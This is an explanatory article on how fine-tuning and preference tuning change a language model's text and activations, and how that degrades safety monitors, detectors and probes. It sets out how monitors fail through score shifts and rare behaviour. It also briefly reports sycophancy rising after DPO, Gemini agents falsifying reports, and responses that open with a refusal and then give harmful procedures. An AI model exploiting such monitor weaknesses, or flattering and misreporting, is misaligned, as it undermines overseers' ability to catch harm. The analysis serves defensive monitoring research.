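# How preference tuning changes model outputs, and what that does to monitors built on base-model or human text

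## Monitors, tuned models and the ways their data can differ

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually run smaller systems, called monitors, alongside them to watch for problems. A monitor scores users' messages, the model's replies, or the model's activations, which are the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. Software or staff then act on high scores, for instance by stopping a reply or sending it to a reviewer. Detectors of machine-written text, such as those a teacher might use to check an essay, are also monitors.

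Developers build most monitors from examples, often human writing or text and activations from a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. The deployed model has usually been trained further, first on sample conversations and then on people's preferences between answers. As a result, it writes differently from the base model and computes different activations from the same words. This mismatch can ruin a monitor, leave it unharmed or even help it, depending on what the monitor takes as input and what has changed. A monitor can also do well on one measure while failing on another.

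### From base model to tuned model

A base model is the product of pretraining, in which the developer takes a very large text collection, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's weights so that it gives more probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an open example, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by 100 billion tokens of selected code, mathematics and question-answering text. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given. After a question it may produce an answer or five more questions, since both follow questions on web pages. However, the term "base" is now used more loosely than it was. The second stage of Olmo 3's training deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so a recent base model has already been trained on some assistant-style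 writing before tuning begins.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the next step. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of instructions with good responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. A team of 40 contractors wrote the responses, and the dataset had about 13,000 prompts. Newer datasets are far larger, and language models write much of their text. In a procedure known as distillation, DeepSeek used its large model R1 to curate 800,000 samples, then fine-tuned existing base models on them to make a set of small reasoning models.

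Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model on human judgements of its answers instead of on example answers. The model produces several answers to a prompt, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Their labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the base model, GPT-3, about 85% of the time. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Both figures compare the finished model with GPT-3, so they measure the combined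 effect of SFT and RLHF.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model or a loop of generating and scoring answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from pairs of answers with one marked as better, and adjust the language model directly so that the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Pairs that the model currently orders wrongly count for more in each update, and a frozen copy of the starting model is used to limit drift. The preferences need not come from people. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), in 125,000 of the pairs for Olmo 3, the answer from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters is labelled "better" and the answer from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion is labelled "worse".

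RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference tuning, and a tuned model is one that has been through SFT and preference tuning. Real pipelines are more complicated than this. Olmo 3 adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward for many tasks comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that DeepSeek-R1's recipe runs SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT and reinforcement learning again, with each stage supplying material for the next. Comparing a base model with a released chat model therefore measures the combined effect of all the training in between. Most studies of monitors make only this comparison, but Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3's weights after every stage, so researchers can compare the model just before and just after preference tuning.

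### What the monitors take in

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve detectors of machine-written text, some of them commercial products whose workings are secret. The open detectors are of two types. The first is an ordinary classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on passages labelled "human" or "machine". Two of the classifiers tested were trained on the output of GPT-2, a base model, and one on ChatGPT's. The second type needs no training examples. Fast-DetectGPT (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses an existing language model to work out how probable each token of the passage was, and compares that with the probabilities of the tokens the model might have put there instead. The method rests on the hypothesis that a model pretrained on human writing in bulk will lean towards statistically likely words, while an individual human writer will not.

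Harm classifiers estimate whether the text of a user's prompt, the response, or both breaks a safety policy. Commercial services such as Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool came first, according to *ProGuard* (2025), and were followed by open "guard models", which are language models fine-tuned to output a verdict. WildGuard, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. WildGuard's training corpus contains 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). The responses in any such corpus come from particular models, each with its own habits. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) generated responses with a pool of models, some well aligned and some with reduced safety tuning, to keep the guard from relying on one model's writing style.

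An activation probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, trained on the monitored model's own activations. The builder runs labelled texts through the model and fits the probe to the activations at one layer. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested typical probes for harmful requests. They average the activations over the last eight tokens of a prompt, which gives between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers depending on the model, and learn one weight for each number from at most 450 labelled prompts. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. That is one reason why Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The training texts are "almost always synthetic", according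 to Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, because labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts people most want to monitor.

Uncertainty monitors compare several answers from a model to the same question. If five answers agree in meaning, the monitor treats the answer as reliable, and if they conflict, it flags the answer. The simple versions need no training. The builder only sets a threshold for disagreement, using questions with known answers.

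There are good practical reasons to build monitors on human and base-model data. Human text is plentiful, and text written before chat models existed does not have to be labelled as human. Detectors that need both human and machine text can use existing datasets such as HC3, in which *Detecting the Machine* (2026) counts 23,363 distinct questions, each with a human answer and a ChatGPT answer. Base models are also available before their successors. Each of the four base models in Tsatsos's study had at least two successors within months, and training a new probe for each successor would mean collecting labelled prompts, extracting activations and fitting the probe all over again. A monitor that has to be ready on release day also cannot use examples of the released model's own misbehaviour, because nobody has seen any yet.

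### Four kinds of shift

"Dataset shift" is the statistical term for a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it is used on. The usual taxonomy, set out in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), distinguishes changes in the inputs, in how common each class is, and in the relation between inputs and classes. These correspond roughly to text shift, prevalence shift and meaning shift. Tuned language models require a fourth category, representation shift, because a probe's inputs can change even when the texts stay the same.

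**Text shift** is a change in which texts the monitor receives. A spam filter trained on a law firm's e-mail will receive different messages at a secondary school, even though the definition of spam is the same. Text shift can affect all four kinds of monitor, including probes, because the activations a probe reads are computed from text. Lenin and colleagues give an example of how a generator's habits can affect a monitor. In the first corpus they built, only 2.2% of the unsafe responses contained any harmless text before the harm began, because models with weak safety training tend to start answering at once. A guard trained on this corpus learnt to classify by the prompt and largely ignore the response. When tested on matched pairs, in which one prompt has a safe and an unsafe response, it classified both correctly only 13.9% of the time. A model that opens with caveats and then drifts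 into harmful detail would produce text unlike most of this guard's training data.

The same problem arises for probes when the model's weights stay fixed. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trained probes on written transcripts of a model reasoning through dilemmas, then tested them on the model's own runs. Although the instructions for writing the transcripts included excerpts of the model's real reasoning, the transcripts differed from it "in texture". As a result, the probes carried no information about the label until the reasoning was under way. Neither this experiment nor the guard's failure involves preference tuning, but both show that a monitor can fail when the text comes from a different author, and tuning in effect changes the author.

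**Representation shift** is a change in the activations that the same text produces, because the model's weights have changed. Tsatsos fed identical prompts to base models and their successors and compared the direction, in activation space, from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. The direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the old probes still ranked the prompts about as well as before. The successors had been through distillation or a developer's whole post-training, so the rotation can't be attributed to preference tuning alone.

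A text classifier with its own weights cannot detect this shift. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) notes that four guard models, including Llama Guard 3, work from raw text and have no access to the activations of the model they guard. For detectors that score a passage by its probability, the effect depends on which model does the scoring. In what Bao and colleagues call the white-box setting, the suspected model does the scoring, so changing its weights changes the score of the same passage. In the black-box setting, a surrogate model does the scoring, and changes to the suspected model's weights can affect the result only through the text.

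When the monitor is itself a chat model, tuning may also have changed how it judges text. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes on the models' activations separated the human and AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and those answers were worse on average after post-training. In the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, the change came during SFT, before any preference tuning. On a second task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training improved the answers.

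**Prevalence shift** is a change in how often the monitored behaviour occurs. A flu test works the same way all year, but far fewer of the people who take it in July have flu than in January. Prevalence shift can affect any monitor, and tuning can make a behaviour more or less common. InstructGPT's toxic outputs became rarer, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports an increase in sycophantic agreement (going along with a user's view at the expense of accuracy) in the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed up through the reinforcement learning that followed. The before-and-after DPO comparison isolates the effect of preference tuning.

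**Meaning shift** is a change in how likely the monitored behaviour is, given the same text or the same score. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden turn in the economy that makes an applicant with the same income and debts a worse risk. For a harm classifier, the opening words "I can't help with that" mark a harmless response if the model only ever refuses outright. But Lenin and colleagues also collected responses that open with a refusal and then give the procedure anyway. If tuning makes these more common, the same opening becomes weaker evidence that a response is harmless. Meaning shift can affect any monitor and is the hardest of the shifts to deal with. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods that estimate how common a class is, reports no known method designed to counter it.

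The categories overlap. When a behaviour becomes rarer, a given score becomes weaker evidence of it, so a prevalence shift causes a meaning shift in the scores. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that moving all the data in one direction can also cause a meaning shift, and a text shift or a representation shift may move a monitor's scores in this way.

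| Monitor | Takes in | Usual material | Can representation shift reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector of machine text | A passage | Human text and the output of one or a few models | No |
| Probability-based detector | A passage and a scoring model's probabilities | No training; a threshold set on human text | Only if the monitored model does the scoring |
| Harm classifier | Prompt, response or both | Collected and synthetic conversations with safety labels | No |
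| Activation probe | Activations at one or more layers | Labelled texts, often synthetic, run through one model | Yes |
| Uncertainty monitor | Several answers to one question | Questions with known answers | Only if it also uses the model's probabilities or activations |

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Nearly all these monitors give each item a single score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarizes performance without a threshold, as the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

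Suppose a monitor's scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless outputs and 3 for harmful ones. This gap is realistic, since Bao and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT gives machine-written passages scores around 3 and human passages scores close to 0. Tsatsos derives that, for two normal distributions with equal spread, AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the means in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With d = 3, AUROC is 0.98. If the builder accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless outputs, the threshold is 2.33, and 75% of harmful outputs score above it.

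Now the developer tunes the model and leaves the threshold alone. The table shows what happens if the scores move by one unit.

| What tuning does to the scores | AUROC | FPR at 2.33 | TPR at 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Both groups move down by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Both groups move up by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |
| Only the harmful group moves down by 1 | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
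| Only the harmful group moves up by 1 | 0.998 | 1% | 95% |

When the scores of harmful and harmless outputs shift by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, so AUROC does not change. Yet after a downward shift of one unit, the monitor misses 63% of harmful outputs instead of 25%, and after an upward shift of one unit, it raises nine times as many false alarms. A score of 2.33 is at first about twelve times as common among harmful outputs as among harmless ones, but after the upward shift it is more common among harmless ones. Moving the threshold one unit in the same direction as the scores would fully restore the original performance, if the operator knew that the scores had shifted and by how much.

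If only the harmful group moves down, the catch rate falls to the same 37%, but no threshold restores the old performance because the groups now overlap more. An operator cannot tell this case from the first one by the catch rate alone. Psychologists have long drawn the same distinction in signal detection theory, between a judge's sensitivity and the judge's criterion. Laubrock uses it to show that a bias towards one verdict cannot by itself explain answers that rank the texts backwards.

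The kind of monitor affects which of these cases is likely. For a detector of machine-written text, the harmless group is human writing, and tuning a model does not change what people write. If a surrogate model does the scoring, only the machine-written group's scores can shift, so the false alarm rate stays the same and the ranking gets better or worse. For harm classifiers and probes that judge a model's own output, both groups come from the tuned model, so both groups' scores can shift.

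Real scores are rarely so tidy, and a monitor with a high AUROC can catch less at a low false alarm rate than the example suggests. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified reports on recordings of Gemini models working as agents. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, almost exactly the value in the example. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 18.9% of the falsified runs. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. These results show that a small change in the threshold can greatly change the catch rate, but the comparison with the normal curves is loose because there were only 37 falsified runs and the paper counts false alarms by turn and catches by run.

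Tsatsos set each base-model probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the test suite he had trained the probes on. The same thresholds caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, because those prompts received lower scores. The probes were also less reliable at ranking toxic prompts above safe ones, so a new threshold would have recovered only part of the loss. The models were the same in both tests, so this is purely a text shift from one set of prompts to another.

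### Why rare behaviour makes flags less reliable

The share of a monitor's flags that are correct depends on how common harmful outputs are (their prevalence), which TPR and FPR don't measure. At its original settings, the monitor from the example has a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 1%. If it checks a million outputs and 5% are harmful, it flags 37,500 of the 50,000 harmful outputs and 9,500 harmless ones, so about 80% of its flags are correct. If 0.1% are harmful, it flags 750 of the 1,000 harmful outputs and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags are correct.

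The monitor catches the same share of harm and raises false alarms at the same rate in both cases. But a reviewer who used to find a real problem in four out of five flags now finds one in fourteen, and may well conclude that the monitor is broken. Successful safety tuning alone can cause this drop by making the model misbehave less often. If scores for both groups also rise by one unit, false alarms increase to about 92,000 per million outputs and the share of correct flags falls to about 1%.

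Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for their Gemini probes by minimizing a weighted error on validation data. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare. The probe they selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts in the test set and missed 8.6% of short attacks. If one prompt in ten thousand were an attack (a made-up figure), about one in 80 of its flags would be correct.

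## How preference tuning changes what a model writes

If preference tuning balanced the reward perfectly against the penalty for drift, a short formula would give the new probability of every possible response. Real training only approximates this balance, but the formula shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model's responses.

### The ideal solution

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model (the frozen copy from which tuning starts) gives to response y, let π(y) be the probability under the model in training, and let r(y) be the reward. KL-regularised reinforcement learning looks for the π that maximises

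E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as the probabilities become more different. β is the penalty per nat of divergence.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the rule that probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

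r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

so log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials,

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that nothing does better. For any π, the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes exactly where π equals π*.

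Physicists knew this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution long before language models existed. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probabilities by exp(0) = 1, exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(4) ≈ 54.6. The products are 0.5, 2.22 and 10.92. Dividing each by their sum, 13.64, gives the tuned probabilities. The table also includes two other values of β and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread.

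| | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| β = 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.61 |

At β = 0.5 the average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.76. Subtracting the drift penalty of 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46 leaves a net reward of 1.31. A model that always answered C would get a reward of 2 but a drift penalty of 0.80, so its net reward would be slightly lower, at 1.20.

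Preference tuning can make outputs more varied or less varied. With β = 2, entropy rises because the reward makes responses that were rare under the reference model more likely. Variety falls when β is small relative to the differences in reward, and it falls at larger values of β if the reward favours what the model already tended to write.

The density ratio π*(y)/π₀(y) depends only on the reward, apart from the constant Z. It is 4.0 for C and 0.07 for A. Some detectors of machine-written text use a similar ratio as their score. Two responses with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other, so the ideal solution adds no preference for features that don't affect the reward.

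But small differences in reward can have large effects. Suppose the reward model scores an answer with bullet points 0.5 higher than the same answer in plain paragraphs. Tuning then multiplies the odds of the bulleted version by 2.7 if β = 0.5, and by 148 if β = 0.1.

### Where real training departs from the formula

*DPO-Shift* (2025) notes that the reference model is usually the model after SFT, not the base model. The formula therefore describes only the changes made after SFT.

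Theorists also disagree about how much protection the KL penalty gives. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal solution gives a nonzero probability to every response the reference model could produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on a few responses. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can still be tiny. In the last row of the table, A has a probability of about five in a billion, too low for a user or a monitor ever to see it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself creates the pressure to collapse. On this view the penalty only counteracts that pressure, and whether it does so enough depends on the choice of β. The toy case fits this account better.

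A neural network may also be unable to represent the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong. Ideally, tuning would remove the wrong answers and keep the right ones in their old proportions. If the network cannot reach that distribution and β is small, the paper predicts that training will settle on a few right answers. The prediction is qualitative, but it means that real models can end up less varied than the formula implies.

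DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, but in practice it can raise the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one while making both less probable. *DPO-Shift* found that the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected responses dropped sharply after DPO. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the lost probability can go to responses outside the pair, especially those that were already likely under the SFT model. A tuned model may therefore acquire patterns that no rater approved.

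Finally, some developers leave out the KL penalty. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, describe the last stage of Olmo 3's training as reinforcement learning on checkable answers with no KL penalty, so the formula does not apply to that stage.

### Length and favourite words

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that aligned models tend to write longer responses, each covering information that the base model would have spread over several responses. They studied alignment as a whole, so the extra length could come from SFT, preference tuning or both.

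Researchers know more about vocabulary. Soon after ChatGPT's release, readers noticed a jump in the use of words such as "delve" and "intricate" in scientific papers. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) could identify RLHF only as a plausible cause. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) strengthened the case by identifying words that a Llama model overused and finding that human evaluators tended to favour text containing them. If raters prefer such words even slightly, exponential reweighting would amplify that preference into overuse.

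Both studies relied on hand-picked lists of words. In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) used a calculation over every word instead. They took 42,000 biomedical abstracts from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and cut each in half. Six base models with four to eight billion parameters, and their tuned versions, continued the first halves, always choosing the most probable next token. The researchers compared these continuations with the second halves that people had written. To stop long or repetitive texts from distorting the counts, they took a window of 50 tokens from each continuation and recorded only whether a word appeared in it.

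Their Triangulated Preference Shift asks how much of a tuned model's overuse of a word arose after the base stage. Let H, B and I be the shares of human, base-model and tuned-model windows that contain the word. Then

shift = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

In the paper's example, a word appears in 10% of human windows, 12% of base-model windows and 20% of tuned-model windows. The tuned model's rate is 10 percentage points above the human rate and 8 points above the base model's. The shift is the smaller of these two rises, 8 points, minus the 2 points by which the base model exceeds the human rate, which leaves 6 points.

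The tuned models used "furthermore" in 7.7 points more windows than people did. Its shift was 7.5 points, so almost all the excess arose after the base stage. By contrast, the base models already overused "suggest" by 9.6 points, and the tuned models overused it by 9.3. The largest shifts were in very ordinary words, above all "to", "these" and "this", while the better-known markers "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial" had smaller shifts.

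Whether tuning makes a model's vocabulary less human depends on which words are counted. Over all words, five of the six tuned models were closer to human usage than their base models were. When Juzek and colleagues counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the pattern reversed in four families and weakened in the other two. Base models also overuse some words. For example, they overused "result" by 13.2 points, and it is not among the tuned models' twenty most overused words.

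Despite its name, the score cannot separate preference optimisation from instruction tuning, because it compares only a base model with a finished one, as Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) acknowledge in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*. To compare model families, they scored each model's whole output and divided the tuned model's score by the base model's, so a ratio of 1 would mean no extra shift. The ratio was 1.73 for Falcon 3, 1.42 for OLMo 2, 1.41 for Gemma 3 and 1.19 for Llama 3.1. A detector that learns the words one family overuses may therefore find fewer of them in another's output.

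### Formatting, and a dissenting study

Tuned models are also known for using headings and bulleted lists. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) counted 24 features of style in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 models, eight of them tuned. He then compared the rates with those in large samples of pretraining text. On average, headings appeared at 169 times the rate in the pretraining text, bullet points at 31 times, numbered lists at 19 times and semicolons at 3%.

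But Mahapatra's explanation conflicts with most earlier work. He compared four base models with their tuned versions, found no statistically significant difference in any pair, and concluded that tuning does not cause the style. The table shows how many times more common the features were in model output than in pretraining text, averaged over all 24.

| Model | Base | Tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
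| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The average more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and in OLMo it rose thirteenfold. Even the thirteenfold rise was not statistically significant, so the test has little power to detect differences, and a non-significant result is poor evidence that there is no difference.

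The average is a problem because the ratios differ so widely. Tuned OLMo used headings at 2,097 times the baseline rate, and that feature alone contributes 87 of OLMo's 104.6 average in the table. Headings were also about 800 times rarer in OLMo's baseline sample than in the one used for the other models, so the same number of headings would produce a far larger ratio for OLMo. The Mistral comparison is also flawed because it pairs version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned one.

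Mahapatra disagrees with Juzek and colleagues mostly because of the choice of measure and test, and their results are fairly compatible. The one model in both studies, Llama 3.1 8B, suggests that the disagreement is not due to the studies using different models. It is the only pair in which Mahapatra's average fell, and it also has the lowest of the ratios that Ming and colleagues give in their text. OLMo 2 shows a large shift in both studies, though they tested different sizes of the model.

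Part of Mahapatra's argument still holds. Pretraining text contains many kinds of document, whereas his fifteen prompts all asked for expository essays, on subjects such as remote work and climate change. He calls this difference "context shift", and it affects base models too. The four base models used the 24 features at three to twelve times the baseline rate on average, and the base version of Llama 3.1 had the highest rate of "delve into". Differences between a chatbot's essays and general web text therefore come partly from the kind of text requested, not only from tuning. Juzek and colleagues avoid this problem because their human, base and tuned texts all continue the same abstracts.

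Studies of style beyond single words mostly find base models closer to people than tuned models are. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scores texts on six dimensions of style, and the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human writing overall. A tuned version of GPT-3.5 did badly on some texts, which scored nearly the same as each other on two dimensions. *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025) found that tuned models' word-order preferences matched human data less well than their base models' did.

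*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) suggests that tuned models rely on a few response templates. Blocking tokens that those templates depend on reduced the quality of three tuned models' answers by between 17% and 48%. For their base models, the change ranged from an 11% loss to a 7% gain. Like the other studies of style, this one covers post-training as a whole rather than preference tuning alone.

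### Variety between answers

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared models after RLHF with models after SFT alone, which isolates the effect of preference tuning. They found that RLHF reduced variety among answers to the same prompt and among answers to different prompts. Later studies try to explain this result.

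Karouzos and colleagues tracked the loss of diversity through each training stage of Olmo 3. The seven-billion-parameter model comes in a "Think" version, which reasons at length before answering, and an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. A third group of models, "RL-Zero", is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. The researchers generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from summarising to story writing. They converted each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured diversity as the average distance between pairs. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

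| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed more variety than DPO in both versions, so comparing the base model with the finished one would greatly overstate the effect of preference tuning. DPO's effect ranged from 4 to 23 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data. Two related teacher models wrote the Think examples, which left DPO little variety to remove, while the Instruct examples came from more sources. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because Instruct's SFT starts from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base model. The Instruct figure of −38 therefore combines a steep loss in Think's SFT with a partial recovery in Instruct's.

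On story prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model was telling much the same story in different words. Two researchers using different measures could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the outputs became more varied. For monitors that compare several answers to one question, the relevant measure is variety in meaning.

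Lake and colleagues doubt that the loss of variety matters much, arguing that quality control and aggregation explain most of it. Tuning removes irrelevant and unhelpful answers, which had made the base model look varied, and combines the contents of several answers into one. If hiking appears in one base-model answer and a museum in the next, a tuned model may include both in every answer. The answers are then more alike, but the user still gets both suggestions.

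Karouzos and colleagues tested the first half of this argument on tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity among correct answers only. If quality control explained the whole loss of diversity, correct answers would be as varied as before tuning. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, which supports Lake and colleagues. But 38% remained on MBPP, another programming test, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. Quality control thus explains nearly all of the loss on some tasks and only a small part on others.

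This test does not cover aggregation, which matters most for open questions. Aggregation seems unlikely to explain the loss of variety in the stories, since one story cannot contain several others the way a list of suggestions can. But a judge model chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, so some of the lost variety may have been bad writing.

Even if Lake and colleagues are right about usefulness, tuning still changes the text a monitor receives. A classifier trained on short answers with one idea each will receive long ones with several. More encouragingly, they also found that base models given a few examples and some hints about content produced responses as similar to the tuned models' responses as those were to one another. This fits the formula, in which tuning makes existing responses more or less likely but creates no new ones. A developer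 could therefore, in principle, get assistant-style training text from a base model before the tuned one exists.

### What changes when the training data come from another domain

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) also ran a more controlled experiment on preference tuning itself, in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They started from two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, and carried out every later stage themselves. They compared five methods of preference tuning, training on one domain and testing on another. The pairs of domains were Reddit posts and news articles for summaries, engineering and cooking for questions, and cybercrime and violence for safety.

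The choice of data often mattered more than the choice of method. The strongest results usually came from "pseudo-labelling", in which a larger teacher model writes responses for the new domain and the researchers mark them as better than the originals. A judge model preferred base Llama's news summaries to the human-written ones 16% of the time, and this rose to 83% after SFT on the teacher's summaries, without any preference tuning. Pseudo-labelling also caused mode collapse. This agrees with the Olmo 3 results, where the steepest loss of variety followed training on text from two teachers.

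In the safety tests, the effect of preference tuning on the rate of harmful output varied widely. OpenAI's moderation tool rated 36% of base Olmo 3's responses to cybercrime prompts as safe. The figure rose to 75% when the researchers applied Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable, directly to the base model. There was no SFT, so this change comes from preference tuning alone. With SFT and KTO both on pseudo-labelled data, the figure reached 99.8%. Yet two of the models tuned by PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, stayed at about 37%. A preference-tuned model may therefore produce harmful text in most of its answers to such prompts or in almost none, and an operator cannot infer the size of a prevalence shift from the name of the training method.

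### Changes token by token

Researchers can also locate the changes inside a text by taking a response from the trained model and checking, at each position, how the earlier model ranks the token that the trained model chose. A position is unshifted if the token ranks first for both models, and shifted if it falls outside the earlier model's top three.

*The Imitation Game* (2026) applied this test to a base model and its version after SFT on reasoning data. Even after SFT, the base model's first choice stayed in place at 78.9% of positions, which count as unshifted. Another 5.5% were shifted, and the rest fell in between. Many of the shifted tokens concerned what to say and how to present it rather than the reasoning itself.

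Reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes the model's output even less. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the full next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after such training, on competition mathematics. More than 83% of positions showed almost no change with one training method, and more than 98% with a more tightly constrained one. The changes clustered at the start of responses and, to a lesser extent, at the end, and they mostly moved probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model. SFT on the same model changed far more positions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports the same contrast for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with lower KL divergence and fewer changes in token rank after reinforcement learning than after SFT.

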